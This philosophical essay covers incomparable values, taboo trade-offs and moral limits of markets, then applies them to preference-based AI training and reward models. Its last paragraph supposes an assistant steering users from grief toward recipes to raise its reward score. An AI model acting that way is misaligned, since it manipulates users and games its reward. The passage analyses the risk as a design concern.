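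Some comparisons would be a waste of time. Anderson thinks that only "philistines, snobs, and prigs" would want a guide to the ten billion greatest artworks. Chang replies that almost any two works might end up in the same competition. The judges of a youth art prize in New York, for example, would have good reason to ask whether a piece of doggerel is better than a piece of subway graffiti if both were entered. Anderson could agree, but she would then have to say that the two works became comparable when somebody announced the prize. Announcing a prize could reasonably make the question worth asking, but it is odd to say that it changes whether the works themselves are comparable.

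Anderson also wants to leave room for moods and whims, as when someone decides how to spend a free Sunday afternoon. Chang points out that a diner who is free to choose a dessert on a whim can still have a reason to compare the cake with the mousse, such as wanting to know which is more nutritious. The comparison can therefore be possible and useful even though she is free to ignore it.

In Anderson's most important cases, two goods have such different roles in our thinking that she considers it incoherent to rank them. Suppose the only way to save your dying mother is to give up a friendship. According to Anderson, ranking your mother against your friend would mean either trying to have as many mothers and friends in the world as possible, for as long as possible, or having the same attitude to both in different degrees. But you love your mother as a mother and your friend as a friend. She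 says intrinsic value generally gives people and things a *status*, which determines how we should treat them, rather than a *weight*.

Chang answers that we can compare two goods even when no unit measures both, and that doing so doesn't commit us to maximizing anything. A close friendship, for example, is better than a stick of bubble gum. This seems right. Anderson gives good reasons to doubt that mothers and friends differ only in how much of a single value they have, but those reasons don't rule out true comparisons between them.

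Her case against maximizing needs less than that. A ranking alone is enough to choose the best of several certain outcomes, but to calculate expected value we multiply each outcome's value by its probability, and a ranking doesn't include numerical values. We could try to construct a scale from someone's preferences among gambles, as we did for the owner of the bracelet. But this works only if, for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. If Nina can't rank the two careers, she presumably can't rank every gamble that has them as prizes.

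### The wedding and the operation

If Anderson is right, people must have a way to choose without ranking goods by overall value. She says they should give each good its due, which means finding an act that adequately expresses all the attitudes called for.

Leah has promised to be a witness at a friend's wedding on Saturday. Her mother has an emergency operation on Thursday and comes home on Friday unable to get out of bed. Leah can choose what to do without deciding whether her mother is worth more than her friend. Going to the wedding would mean leaving her mother helpless so as not to miss a celebration, which is hard to reconcile with loving her. Staying at home needn't show a lack of regard for her friend if Leah phones him at once, explains, and helps him find another witness. So she should stay. If her brother could look after their mother for the day, she should go, because going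 would no longer show a lack of love, and staying away would slight her friend.

The method is less helpful when every act would fail somebody. If the wedding were in a hospital because the groom was dying, and no one else could look after her mother, Leah could not give both of them their due. She would have to compare the two failures to decide which would be worse. Chang thinks that every justified choice depends on comparing the alternatives. For example, a promise to attend a wedding can't justify going if you also promised to attend your uncle's funeral and attending the funeral would do more to honor your promises.

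Chang is persuasive about acts, but this doesn't mean that people have to compare the goods their acts affect. Leah may be sure that leaving her mother alone would be worse than missing the wedding, but have no opinion on which of the two people is more valuable. If someone told her that it must be her mother, she could point out that missing the wedding becomes the worse choice when her brother arrives.

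Another worry is how Leah can tell what her acts would express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Anderson among the pluralists who appeal to practical wisdom, Aristotle's name for the good judgment of an experienced and virtuous person, and warns that this ability can look like magical vision. Anderson can at least say what the wise person is looking for, but more guidance would help when two sensible people disagree about whether missing a wedding is a slight.

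Nina's choice differs from Leah's because neither career would fail anybody. Amartya Sen distinguishes choosing an option that is at least as good as every other from choosing one that is no worse than any other. Nina can't do the first, but she can do the second by taking either the better-paid orchestra job or the law job. Chang warns that permitting any choice of the second kind could leave people worse off. Nina might take the better-paid orchestra job, leave it for the law job, and later leave that for an orchestra job at the original salary. Each time, the new job would be no worse than the one she left, but she would end up with a job paying $500 a year less than her first.

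Broome replies that people do change their minds about careers, and that a change is puzzling only if Nina has not repudiated her earlier choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a career is worth having partly because one sticks with it, so the reasons for choosing one are also reasons against constantly switching. Anderson can give a similar reply, because after five years in an orchestra Nina is no longer choosing between two job offers.

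### Selling a friend

Raz has a more ambitious argument about friendship and money. If someone offered you a large sum to leave your husband or wife for a month, you would probably refuse indignantly. Yet people accept well-paid jobs that take them away from home for just as long, and nobody thinks they have sold their marriages. Raz concludes that the direct exchange has a symbolic meaning that the indirect one lacks. Taking cash to stay away shows that companionship is for sale, whereas a job is one part of a life that also has to accommodate companionship.

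According to Raz, our refusal to trade companionship for money expresses the judgment that the two are incomparable, and nobody can be a true companion or friend without making this judgment. He rejects the alternative that people think friendship is *better* than money, because they would then be happy to buy friends, and they aren't. He thinks someone who would sell a friend has chosen a life without friendship, which may be good in other ways, and has not made a mistake about value.

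Chang doubts that friends must consider friendship incomparable with money. If you think your friendship with Eve is worth more than a dollar, you surely haven't stopped being her friend, though being willing to *sell* the friendship for a dollar would be different. Calling friendship incomparable with money is also a poor way to express high regard for it, because money is then equally incomparable with friendship. Similarly, someone who calls a limerick incomparable with elevator music isn't praising the limerick.

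She also argues that refusing a trade doesn't show that its terms are incomparable. A person might rank avoiding any sale of friendship first, having the friendship second, and having the money third. This person would neither sell a friend nor buy one, but would still think that friendship is better than money. Raz admits that such a ranking fits people's choices, but he denies that they hold it, since they don't accuse those who prefer money of acting against reason. Chang replies that sometimes they should, because someone who lacks only friends and luxuries, and could get either with equal ease, makes a mistake if he chooses the luxuries.

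People may also refuse to buy friends simply because it can't be done. Friendship requires a shared history and real concern for the other person, and money can't immediately produce either. Chang imagines a rich and lonely man who could trade his yacht to God for a life that included a friend. The man would be foolish to refuse on the ground that friendship is above money.

Chang's other main reply uses trivial examples of lofty goods. She describes a friendship with the local butcher that consists of halfhearted small talk about the weather and each other's children. It is better to have this friendship than not, but Chang thinks that, leaving aside its further effects, it is clearly not better than a million dollars' worth of things to enjoy. Similarly, nobody would say that the freedom to drink cranberry juice in public is worth more than a billion dollars. If some friendships are better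 than some sums of money and others are worse, friendship and money can't be incomparable merely because they are such different kinds of thing.

Chang suggests that people who call two things incomparable often mean that one is *emphatically* better. Your friendship with Eve is emphatically better than a million dollars if it is better than that sum or any larger one. This can be true of Eve without being true of the butcher.

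Her examples make a strong case that we can compare friendships with money, but they are less informative about whether we may exchange one for the other. Suppose the billionaire in her essay offered you the million to end your friendship with the butcher, and you accepted. Even if you were right that the money was worth more than the friendship, the butcher might feel insulted when he found out. Raz's observation about cash and jobs still holds as a point about conduct. Being a friend rules out certain transactions, and a friend can respect that rule while having any opinion, or none, about how friendship compares with money.

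### The hospital director

Psychologists have studied how people react when others break such rules. Fiske and Tetlock, in *Taboo Trade-offs*, observe that people find it offensive, not just difficult, to be asked to put a price on their children, their loyalty to their country or acts of friendship. They call an exchange of this kind a *taboo trade-off*. They explain the reaction partly by Alan Fiske's theory that people conduct their relationships on a few basic models, including sharing in common and trading at a price. In this theory, the offense comes from applying the rules of one kind of relationship to another.

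Incomparability alone wouldn't explain why people take offense at being asked whether a child is worth more than a car. People aren't outraged to be asked whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, though that question is much harder to answer.

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues tested such reactions experimentally. In one study, 228 people each read one of eight versions of a story about Robert, who runs health care management at a large hospital. In half of the versions, Robert faced a *tragic* trade-off, in which he could save only one of two boys who each needed a new liver. In the other half, he faced a *taboo* trade-off between saving one boy and keeping $1 million for the hospital's other needs. The versions also differed in what Robert chose and in whether he decided quickly or after long thought.

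Readers condemned Robert for choosing the money over Johnny. Even when he saved Johnny, they thought less of him if he had deliberated for a long time than if he had decided at once. When he had to choose between two boys, they thought better of him if he had taken a long time to decide.

This pattern is hard to explain if readers thought that a child's life and $1 million were incomparable. They evidently believed that Robert should have seen immediately which mattered more, so they thought the life was better than the money, perhaps emphatically better in Chang's sense. They objected to his treating the money as a serious alternative. The tragic version is closer to a case of incomparability, and readers wanted him to think hard in that version.

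Jane Beattie and Sema Barlas got a similar result in a study that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. They asked people to choose among ordinary commodities, stand-ins for commodities, such as money, and goods that can't be transferred or that lose value when sold, such as friendship. People tended to choose goods of the last kind, and they found the choice between these and money the easiest. Beattie and Barlas infer that people were following a rule rather than calculating. Following a rule about which of the two to choose would be strange if people believed that neither was better.

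Opposition to a market is even weaker evidence that people object to comparing a good with money. The blog post *Tetlock and Taboo* reports that 90 percent of the people in Tetlock's surveys opposed markets in human organs and in adoption. Someone could oppose these markets because she fears that the poor will be exploited, yet have no objection to comparing a kidney with a sum of money.

The rules are also less absolute than people make them sound. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) studied values that people say they would never trade. Some people say, for example, that no economic gain could justify clear-cutting an old forest. Asking people to think of counterexamples somewhat changed their answers, as one would expect if "never" was partly a way of showing how much they cared.

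So the experiments are better evidence of a social rule than of incomparable values. It is less clear whether the rule forbids comparing or only being seen to compare. Governments limit what they will spend to rescue a sailor from a sunken submarine, as Chang notes, and the public tolerates this so long as nobody names a price for the sailor. But Tetlock and colleagues think that people are also protecting themselves from their own thoughts. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Tetlock the Prophet*, they describe a struggle to protect both "private selves and public identities" from contamination. Participants in their experiments responded to taboo trade-offs with *moral cleansing*, trying to reaffirm the value under threat, even though someone else had proposed the trade. This suggests that the rule applies to private thought too, but the participants knew that researchers would read their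 answers and may have worried about how they looked. Experiments in which people receive real payments are a better test than stories about an imaginary director.

Anderson's theory of action explains the findings about Robert better than her account of incomparability does. The rule he broke has the form of an expressive norm against treating saving money as a reason to let a child die. Someone who takes a long time to decide to save the child has already given the money more consideration than the norm allows. Similarly, a father who spent an evening working out whether his daughter was worth more than his car would insult her, even if he correctly concluded that she was.

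## Markets, gifts and the wrong way to treat a good

In *The Ethical Limitations of the Market*, Anderson (1990) proposed a theory of what makes economic goods different from other goods. She has to explain why a hospital director may haggle over the price of bandages but not over a child's life, and she begins with the market. On her account, commodities are the things we properly treat according to the norms of the modern market. So we need to know what those norms are before we can ask whether they suit a particular good.

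Rondel (2021) explains in *Semiotic Limits to Markets Defended* that Anderson finds five norms in markets. Omar follows all of them when he buys a lasagna at a deli. The sale is impersonal, since he and the owner can be strangers. Each may look after his own interests, within the law. The lasagna is an exclusive good, since Omar gets it because he paid and nobody else can eat what he eats. The owner responds to what Omar wants without asking why. If the lasagna is too salty, Omar can go to another deli, but he has no right to help decide the recipe.

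Suppose Omar has broken his leg, and his neighbor Ruth brings him a lasagna. She made it especially for him, without the mushrooms he hates. He will probably do something for her one day, but if he handed her $15 at the door she would be hurt, because he would be ending an exchange of favors that she meant to continue. An essay in Boston Review points out that by market reasoning it is almost always better to give cash, since people usually know their own preferences best. If Ruth had sent $15, Omar could have chosen his own dinner, but he would have missed the sign that she had been thinking about what he likes.

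Anderson contrasts market goods and gifts with goods that people hold in common. People can't divide a street party into shares to take home, and each person enjoys it partly because others do too. Her political examples, according to Pomona College's *Anderson's criticism of markets*, are public roads, parks and schools. Citizens who dislike how the city runs a park can complain, organize and vote, and they have to offer reasons that other citizens could accept.

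| | Market goods | Gifts | Goods held in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is involved** | Strangers will do | People who matter to each other | Neighbors or fellow citizens |
| **Aim** | One's own advantage | The other person's good, and the relationship | Something to enjoy or achieve together |
| **Who has access** | Whoever pays | The person the gift is for | Everyone in the group |
| **What counts** | What the buyer wants, for any reason | What suits this person | Needs and principles people can defend to each other |
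| **If it disappoints** | Leave | Talk about it, or let it pass | Speak up |

Real transactions often mix market norms with personal ones. A village baker may know all her customers and let one of them pay next month. Anderson is describing what people in a market are entitled to expect of each other, and the customer knows that the baker is doing him a kindness by not asking for payment right away.

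### Goods that a sale would destroy

Some goods exist only among people who follow the right norms. The political philosopher Michael Sandel's example is the Nobel Prize. If the committee sold prizes, a buyer would get a medal and a certificate, but not the honor, which consists in the judgment that his work deserves the prize. (Rondel notes that a winner may still sell her medal, because it is only a symbol of the prize.) The same is true of friendship and of part of what people want from marriage. Anderson worries that contracts dividing up the work of a household undermine commitment and intimacy. If a husband and wife billed each other for washing the dishes, the dishes would still get clean, but the couple would no longer be washing them for each other's sake.

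Anderson concludes from such cases that a market can supply a good more efficiently only if it supplies the *same* good. If a city sells its park to a company that charges $5 for admission and looks after the lawns better, people who only wanted a nice lawn have gained. But the company has not supplied the park more efficiently to people who valued it as a place where anyone could go and everybody had a say, because it doesn't provide such a place.

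She also argues that limiting markets can make people freer. By freedom she means access to a wide range of significant options for expressing different ways of valuing things. A ban on sales removes an option for anyone who wants to sell, so her argument works only where sales would drive out other options. Experiments can help show whether they would.

Goods like the Nobel Prize are also rare. In Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition*, the philosopher Debra Satz says that, beyond a few cases such as friendship, how we value something is not closely connected to whether we sell it. People buy spaghetti and still consider food a basic human need. A paid caregiver can love the children she looks after, and a believer can buy a Bible without thinking that the price measures its worth. A kidney works just as well if the patient has paid for it. For most of the goods people argue about,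 Anderson therefore has to show that a sale mistreats someone, even though the good survives. Her most detailed attempt concerns surrogate motherhood.

### Paying a woman to have a child

Anderson criticized arrangements in which a man whose wife could not have children hired a lawyer to find another woman. She would conceive with his sperm, carry the child, and give up her parental rights. According to Joseph (2002), in *Reproduction*, the birth mother received about $10,000 and the lawyer $15,000 or more.

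Anderson begins with the child. Parents have rights over their children, such as the right to decide where a child lives, but they hold these rights in trust and should use them for the child's benefit. In a surrogacy contract, the mother promises to give up her rights for a fee before anybody has asked whether this would be good for the child. The contract therefore treats parental rights like property, and to that extent it treats the child as a commodity, even if the couple who pay the fee go on to love her.

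Anderson also thinks the surrogacy industry denies the mother the respect and consideration she merits. It requires her to suppress any love she comes to feel for the child, and so to separate her feelings from what her body is doing. If she comes to see the pregnancy differently, the brokers treat her change of mind as a risk to manage, when she may be making a serious judgment about her own child. They also take advantage of her generosity. Many surrogates want to help a childless couple as well as earn money, and the brokers encourage the wish to help while they bargain with her on behalf of their client.

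The best-known surrogacy contract came before the New Jersey courts in the 1980s, in the "Baby M" case. Mary Beth Whitehead had agreed not to form, or try to form, a relationship with the child she would conceive, and to have an abortion if the father demanded it after tests found a defect. Anderson concludes that women's reproductive labor is not a commodity. She wants courts to refuse to enforce such contracts and the agencies that arrange them to face criminal penalties.

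Satz (2010), in *Markets in Women's Reproductive Labor*, agrees that surrogacy contracts are especially troubling but rejects most of Anderson's explanation. She denies that they amount to selling babies, because the couple may not abandon or destroy the child and must obey the same laws as other parents. McLachlan and Swales also deny that surrogacy turns children into commodities, and they think courts should enforce the contracts.

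In *Why Commercial Surrogate Motherhood Unethically Commodifies Women and Children* (2000), Anderson replies that her objection concerns how people acquire parental rights. She argues that the contracts allocate these rights according to the adults' wishes, when they should go to whoever would best serve the child's interests. This seems right, but only up to a point. A town that auctioned off the guardianship of its orphans would wrong them even if the winning bidders had to obey every child welfare law. But Satz suggests giving the mother a period in which to change her mind, as many adoption laws do. If a court also had to approve the transfer for the child's sake, surrogacy would hardly resemble an auction.

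Anderson also seems to assume that pregnant women normally come to love the child they are carrying. Satz points out that some women have abortions and that others feel no bond even after birth. Beliefs about which feelings are normal also have an unfortunate history. Until quite recently, people pressed unmarried mothers to give up their babies and thought them selfish if they refused, but thought a married mother unfeeling if she gave up hers. Phillips (2017) discusses ethnographers' complaint that Western critics moralize about surrogacy. The anthropologist Elizabeth Roberts, who interviewed surrogates at a California agency, described them as strong, independent women who took pride in their fertility. Joseph's summary of Anderson's argument includes an estimate that at least 10 percent of surrogate mothers may need therapy afterward, but even if that is right, most could still be content.

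So Anderson can't rely on a claim about what surrogates typically feel, but she doesn't need one. The clause that forbade Whitehead to form a relationship with her child affects only a woman who begins to love the child, and under the contract she was wrong to do so. Even if there are few such women, this is a reason not to hold them to the contract.

It is less clear that the money is to blame. Agmon (2024), in *The moral limits of what, exactly?*, imagines a state that pays women a fixed fee to bear children and assigns the babies to couples by lottery. This would not be a market, but people might still regard the women as rented property. Agmon also imagines Amanda, who carries a child without pay for a couple who treat her merely as a means of getting a baby. She would have much the same complaint as a paid surrogate. Anderson could answer that payment makes such treatment more likely,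 because people who have paid for something tend to think they are entitled to it. That is plausible, but it makes the fee a cause of the wrong rather than the wrong itself.

### Satz and the history of control over women

Satz compares surrogacy with other jobs to find out what is special about it. Athletes let team owners control what they eat and test them for drugs. Soldiers sign contracts that last longer than a pregnancy, and their officers control their bodies when their lives are at stake. Teachers and nurses often care more about the people they serve than their employers do, which resembles the exploitation Anderson describes, and we deal with it by regulating their pay and working conditions. We don't conclude from any of this that fighting or teaching must never be for sale.

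In Satz's view, the difference is that a surrogacy contract gives others control over the body of a *woman*, in a society that has long kept women subordinate by controlling their sexuality and reproduction. A sperm donor sells something his body has produced, but he doesn't give the buyer nine months of control over whether he drinks or smokes. Surrogacy may also strengthen the stereotype of women as baby machines, and it has encouraged courts to define motherhood, like fatherhood, by genetics. Whitehead regained her parental rights because she was the child's genetic mother, while Anna Johnson, who had carried a child conceived from another woman's egg, lost hers. In both cases the judges gave little weight to the pregnancy, the part of reproduction that only women contribute.

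Satz accepts that surrogacy would be much less objectionable if women and men were equals, though she would still want to protect children and make sure that no woman agreed out of desperation. Anderson's theory, by contrast, implies that a contract forbidding a mother to love her child would be disrespectful to her even in an equal society.

Satz and Anderson each seem to be right about part of the problem. Satz can explain why surrogacy might harm women who have nothing to do with it, but her explanation depends on effects she admits are partly speculative. Anderson can explain what was wrong with Whitehead's treatment under the contract, even if the stereotype disappeared. Their practical recommendations are also closer than one might expect. Satz would allow surrogacy contracts, because a ban would drive the practice underground, but she would make them unenforceable and outlaw brokers.

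### The price of being late

Anderson's argument about freedom assumes that market norms can displace other norms. The most famous evidence for this is Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* (2000), a twenty-week study of ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. If a parent came after the centers closed at four o'clock, a teacher had to wait with the child. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six centers then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for parents who came more than ten minutes late, while the other four were a control group. Late arrivals roughly doubled from about eight a week, according to Zviran's *Monetary Fine Encourage Parents to Pick Their Child Late from Daycare*. The centers dropped the fine after twelve weeks, but the parents did not go back to being punctual.

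One explanation fits Anderson's theory very well. Before the fine, a teacher who waited was doing the parents a favor, and considerate people try not to abuse a favor. Once the fine was introduced, parents could think of the extra time as a cheap service. When the fine ended, they seem to have kept thinking of it as a service, which was now free.

Gneezy and Rustichini also offered an explanation that doesn't involve favors. The parents' contract did not specify a penalty for lateness, so they may have feared something worse than a small fine, such as losing their place. If so, they learned from the fine that the owner wasn't going to do anything drastic, and they still knew this after the fine ended. The researchers counted late parents but did not measure what they thought about the teachers, so we can't tell from the results which explanation is correct.

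Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, adapted the study into an online survey that described the day-care center and asked people how they would behave. People expected to be late less often when there was a fine, and the fine did not change their moral view of lateness in the way the first explanation predicts. People who imagine a fine may not behave like parents who actually face one, so the survey doesn't refute the original finding. But it counts against the popular explanation of that finding, since a survey is a reasonable way to find out how people judge lateness.

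### Nuclear waste and blood

The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee found a similar effect in 1993, in a part of central Switzerland where the authorities were considering a site for nuclear waste. They interviewed 305 residents shortly before a referendum, and 50.8 percent said they would accept the waste in their community. The interviewers then asked the same people whether they would accept it if the government also paid each resident a yearly sum, ranging from $2,175 to $6,525. Acceptance fell to 24.6 percent. When the interviewers offered more money to the people who had refused, only one agreed.

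Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked residents whether they took the offer of money as a sign that the site was dangerous, and few did. Many of those who refused said that they could not be bribed. Apparently they had regarded the site as a burden that some community had to bear for the country's sake, and the payment made it look like a private deal. The first view follows the norms of common goods and the second follows those of markets, so the survey supports Anderson more directly than the day-care study does. But it records only what people said before anyone had actually offered them money.

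In *The Gift Relationship* (1971), the British social researcher Richard Titmuss compared Britain's system of unpaid blood donation with the partly commercial system in the United States. He argued that paying for blood made the supply less safe and discouraged people from giving. The economist Kenneth Arrow asked why payment would discourage donors, since people can still give blood for free when others sell theirs. Peter Singer replied that donors give something money can't buy only if blood isn't for sale. Once blood has a price, a donation is equivalent to a small sum of money, and a donor may not think that worth an afternoon of her time.

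Experiments have given some support to both sides. Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson invited Swedish students to take the health examination for new blood donors. Among the women, 52 percent agreed without payment, 30 percent when offered 50 kronor (about $7), and 53 percent when they could give the money to a charity. Payment had no significant effect on the men.

Larger studies of actual donations have mostly found no loss of donors. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim examined nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives in Ohio. Drives that offered donors a small reward, such as a T-shirt or a coupon, collected 15 to 20 percent more blood, although some of the donors would otherwise have gone to a drive nearby. Anderson could reply that a T-shirt is a thank-you present, so the blood is still a gift. This reply works less well for another experiment by the same researchers,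 in which the Red Cross offered gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15. The more valuable cards attracted more donors, as one would expect if people were responding to a price.

The Swedish women and the Swiss residents show that payment can discourage people from doing something they would gladly have done for nothing, but the Ohio donors show that it often doesn't. Anderson's argument that limits on markets protect freedom therefore has to be made separately for each good, and for blood it is fairly weak. Donation rates can't settle her separate claim about what people merit, because more donations would not show that a blood bank was treating its donors well.

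### Is the meaning of money a convention?

Someone could accept the figures from Ohio and still feel that paying for part of a person's body expresses the wrong attitude. Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski call this a *semiotic* objection, and they argue in *Markets without Symbolic Limits* (2015) that all such objections fail. They hold that if you may do something for free, you may do it for money. When selling a thing is wrong, they think this is normally because having it or giving it away would also be wrong.

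Brennan and Jaworski support their view with an example from the Merina people of Madagascar. Merina men are expected to give their wives cash after sex, and not doing so is disrespectful. In much of the West, the same gesture would be an insult. Brennan and Jaworski infer that money has only the meaning a society gives it, and that a society can change that meaning. They would decide whether it should by weighing the advantages and disadvantages. In their view, if people feel that selling a kidney is degrading, and patients die because nobody may sell one, people should stop attaching that meaning to the sale. They still accept regulations that prevent exploitation or protect third parties, as the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of their later book, *Markets without Limits*, explains.

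Rondel replies that they have examined the meaning of money when they should have examined the meaning of the goods. He imagines someone who proposes to distribute everything by lottery, including sexual partners. That person could not defend the proposal by saying that the meaning of lotteries is a convention. The proposal's merit depends on what kind of good a sexual relationship is and whether a lottery suits it. The same question arises about a market, even if people could learn to feel comfortable with one.

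This is a fair account of Anderson's method, but Rondel is less convincing about the Merina. He suggests that respectful sex may not be the same good for them as for Westerners, so their custom doesn't show that one can buy the Western good respectfully. If this reply is always available, no custom anywhere could count against the claim that a sale is disrespectful. Anderson would do better to agree that the cash is respectful there and point out that it follows few of her market norms. The husband is not dealing with a stranger or pursuing his own advantage, and if disappointed he would presumably not just try someone else, so the money looks more like a gift.

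Rondel and Agmon also complain that "market" can mean either a single sale or an institution with prices, competition and laws to support it. Anderson might let one desperate couple pay one willing woman and still oppose an industry. Brennan and Jaworski challenge their critics to name something that people may give away but not sell. That challenge is about single sales, so a critic could fail to meet it and still have a good case against the industry.

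Other critics look for a meaning that doesn't depend on convention. In *Can't Buy Me Love*, Sparks (2017) argues that anyone who buys a good necessarily expresses a preference for it. Anthony Booth, whose view Jonker discusses, holds that accepting a market price communicates that the good can be compared with others. Both may be right, but neither message is very insulting. The believer who buys a Bible for $20 has compared it with the money and preferred it, without disrespecting the Bible.

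A more promising reply is that messages can do damage. According to David Dick's *Impure Semiotic Objections to Markets* (2018), critics of markets usually claim that what a sale communicates causes, constitutes or involves some further wrong. Satz's worry about baby machines is an example. Brennan and Jaworski can say that we should change the message, but one woman deciding whether to become a surrogate can't change it on her own, and the stereotype may harm women for as long as it lasts.

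Layman (2016), in *Expressive Objections to Markets*, grants that the symbolism of markets varies between cultures and that the benefits of markets can matter more than their symbolism. He denies that this defeats expressive objections, because he takes them to concern norms, not symbols. Whitehead's contract shows how this helps Anderson. A society could treat paying a surrogate as a mark of high esteem, and agencies could present the check at a banquet. The clause forbidding her to form a relationship with her child would still disregard her own judgment. Brennan and Jaworski could agree and propose a law against such clauses. They would then be regulating the market to secure the respect that Anderson says the mother merits, and the remaining disagreement would be about whether brokers and clients who had paid for a child would let her change her mind.

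## What preference-based AI training records about values

Companies that build AI assistants collect many preferences from people, and most of these, like Dana's three $12 payments, come without reasons. A language model is a program trained to predict text. To turn one into an assistant, developers commonly use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. They have the model write two responses to the same request, and a rater picks the better one. Engineers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any response a single score. They then adjust the language model so that its responses tend to score well.

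To get from choices to scores, engineers usually rely on the *Bradley–Terry* formula. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the earlier rule of noisy choice, applied to two options with β set to 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so about 73 raters in 100 should prefer A. In training, engineers work backward from the raters' actual choices to the scores that make those choices most probable. Only the gap between scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability. A high score therefore means only that raters would probably prefer the response to one with a lower score, not that the response is good.

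The formula also requires differences between scores to add up. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2, and 88 raters in 100 should prefer A to C. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this assumption is stricter than the consistency economists usually test for. Groups of sensible people can violate it. Suppose one rater ranks three responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so the formula wrongly predicts an even split on every pair.

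Some developers train the language model directly on the choices, without a separate reward model, and some have another AI make the choices. Either way, the basic record is which response was chosen.

### Two raters and a patient

Victor asks his hospital's AI assistant about an operation his surgeon has recommended. One response describes the risks and mentions that he could try medication first. The other says that his surgeon knows best. Two raters, Amira and Paul, both pick the first response, Amira because she thinks Victor has a right to make up his own mind, and Paul because he thinks a patient who never heard about the alternatives might sue. The training data records their choices as identical entries.

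Victor develops a fever after an operation and asks the assistant why. His records show that a nurse gave him the wrong antibiotic. One response tells him about the mistake and explains how to ask for a review. The other says, truthfully, that fevers are common after surgery, and suggests that he rest. Amira picks the candid response because Victor is entitled to know what happened to him. Paul picks the vague one because it would give a lawyer no evidence to use. Paul would change his mind if he learned that candid hospitals faced fewer lawsuits, but Amira's reason would stay the same.

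If all the training data resemble the question about the operation, a reward model that tracks respect for patients and one that tracks legal caution will fit the data equally well. Engineers could not tell from the fit which one they had, though the two would rank the responses about the fever in opposite orders. Adding those responses to the data helps only if most raters agree with Amira. If half agree with Paul, the candid and vague responses will get the same score, just as they would if every rater had found them equally good and chosen at random.

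The raters' motives arguably don't matter as long as new questions resemble the old ones, because the hospital wants good responses and Paul made the right choice about the operation. Developers can also tell raters what to look for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that raters typically judge something narrow, such as how well a response follows the instructions, rather than whether it is good overall. Clear guidelines would bring Paul's choices closer to Amira's, but whoever wrote them would have to anticipate cases like the fever.

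### What alignment papers mean by values

*Value alignment* is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. To find out what researchers in the field take values to be, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read and scored 94 papers for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They found that 79 percent of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82 percent used preferences as a proxy for values, and 9 percent based values on principles. About 87 percent used utility maximization, explicitly or implicitly.

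These figures probably overstate how much preferences dominate the whole field. Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers on training models with human preferences, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept 94, favoring those with the most citations. Researchers who cite papers on preference training are more likely than others to use it. Smart and colleagues also acknowledge that utility maximization is built into the method, so the 87 percent partly reflects how they chose the sample.

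Two people scored each paper, and their agreement varied greatly by question. They agreed about 85 percent of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences and whether it used utility maximization, 75 percent of the time on whether it defined values, and only 53 percent of the time on whether it described values "thickly", as part of people's social lives, or "thinly". The finding that two-thirds of the papers described values thinly therefore deserves little weight. The survey gives an overall agreement rate of around 85 percent, but the rates it lists for its fifteen questions average about 70 percent.

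Someone who makes training run faster doesn't need to define values, but the omission matters when a developer says that a system shares our values. The OpenAI researchers who trained GPT-3, an early language model, to follow instructions were more careful. In a passage that the survey quotes, they said the method matched the model to the preferences of a "specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

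### How the critics use Anderson

Philosophers distinguish *thin* concepts, such as "better", from *thick* ones, such as "honest" or "cruel", which describe a thing as well as evaluate it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call "preference" a thin concept and note that the judgments behind people's preferences mostly use thick ones. They cite Anderson for the idea that such judgments are reasons for action, as when someone goes to a movie because she judges it artistic enough to be worth watching. If an assistant has only the record that she chose this movie over a thriller, it has no basis for deciding whether to suggest an art exhibition or another film with the same star.

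They also cite Anderson, along with Chang, on goods that share no scale. Nina, who ranked neither the orchestra nor the law firm above the other, shows what happens when such judgments go through the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose many people like her compare the careers in pairs, and have to pick one each time. Nine in ten pick the orchestra job with the $500 raise over the same job without it. When they compare law with either orchestra job, they pick at random and split evenly. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting scores are roughly these:

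| | Score |
|---|---|
| **Orchestra with the raise** | 0.58 |
| **Law firm** | 0 |
| **Orchestra without the raise** | −0.58 |

These scores predict that 64 percent of people would choose the better-paid orchestra job over law, though only half did. They also understate the one clear preference these people have, predicting that 76 percent would choose the raise when 90 percent did. An assistant trained only to maximize its score would always recommend the better-paid orchestra job over law. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about this kind of steering, in which a system reliably promotes one outcome before the people affected have formed a preference. Letting raters answer "neither" wouldn't help much, because a single score can at best approximate that answer with a tie.

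Anderson also observes that people have different aims and obligations in different roles, such as parent and worker. From this, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues infer that a single score can be adequate within a narrow setting where people are willing to trade their values off, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or doing math homework. They think it is inadequate for an assistant that helps someone with everything over many years. The division is sensible, but the settings aren't always easy to tell apart. A woman who asks for the cheapest flight home because her mother is dying is planning a trip, but she may not be willing to trade hours for dollars at her usual rate.

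A developer could give the assistant a different scoring rule for each setting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that if the system adds up its rewards across settings, it will have an incentive to steer toward those where it is easier to score well. For example, an assistant that scores better on recipes than on grief could raise its total by changing the subject from grief to recipes. The danger is greatest for a system that plans over a long period, since a system that learns from one response at a time has less to gain by influencing what the user asks next.

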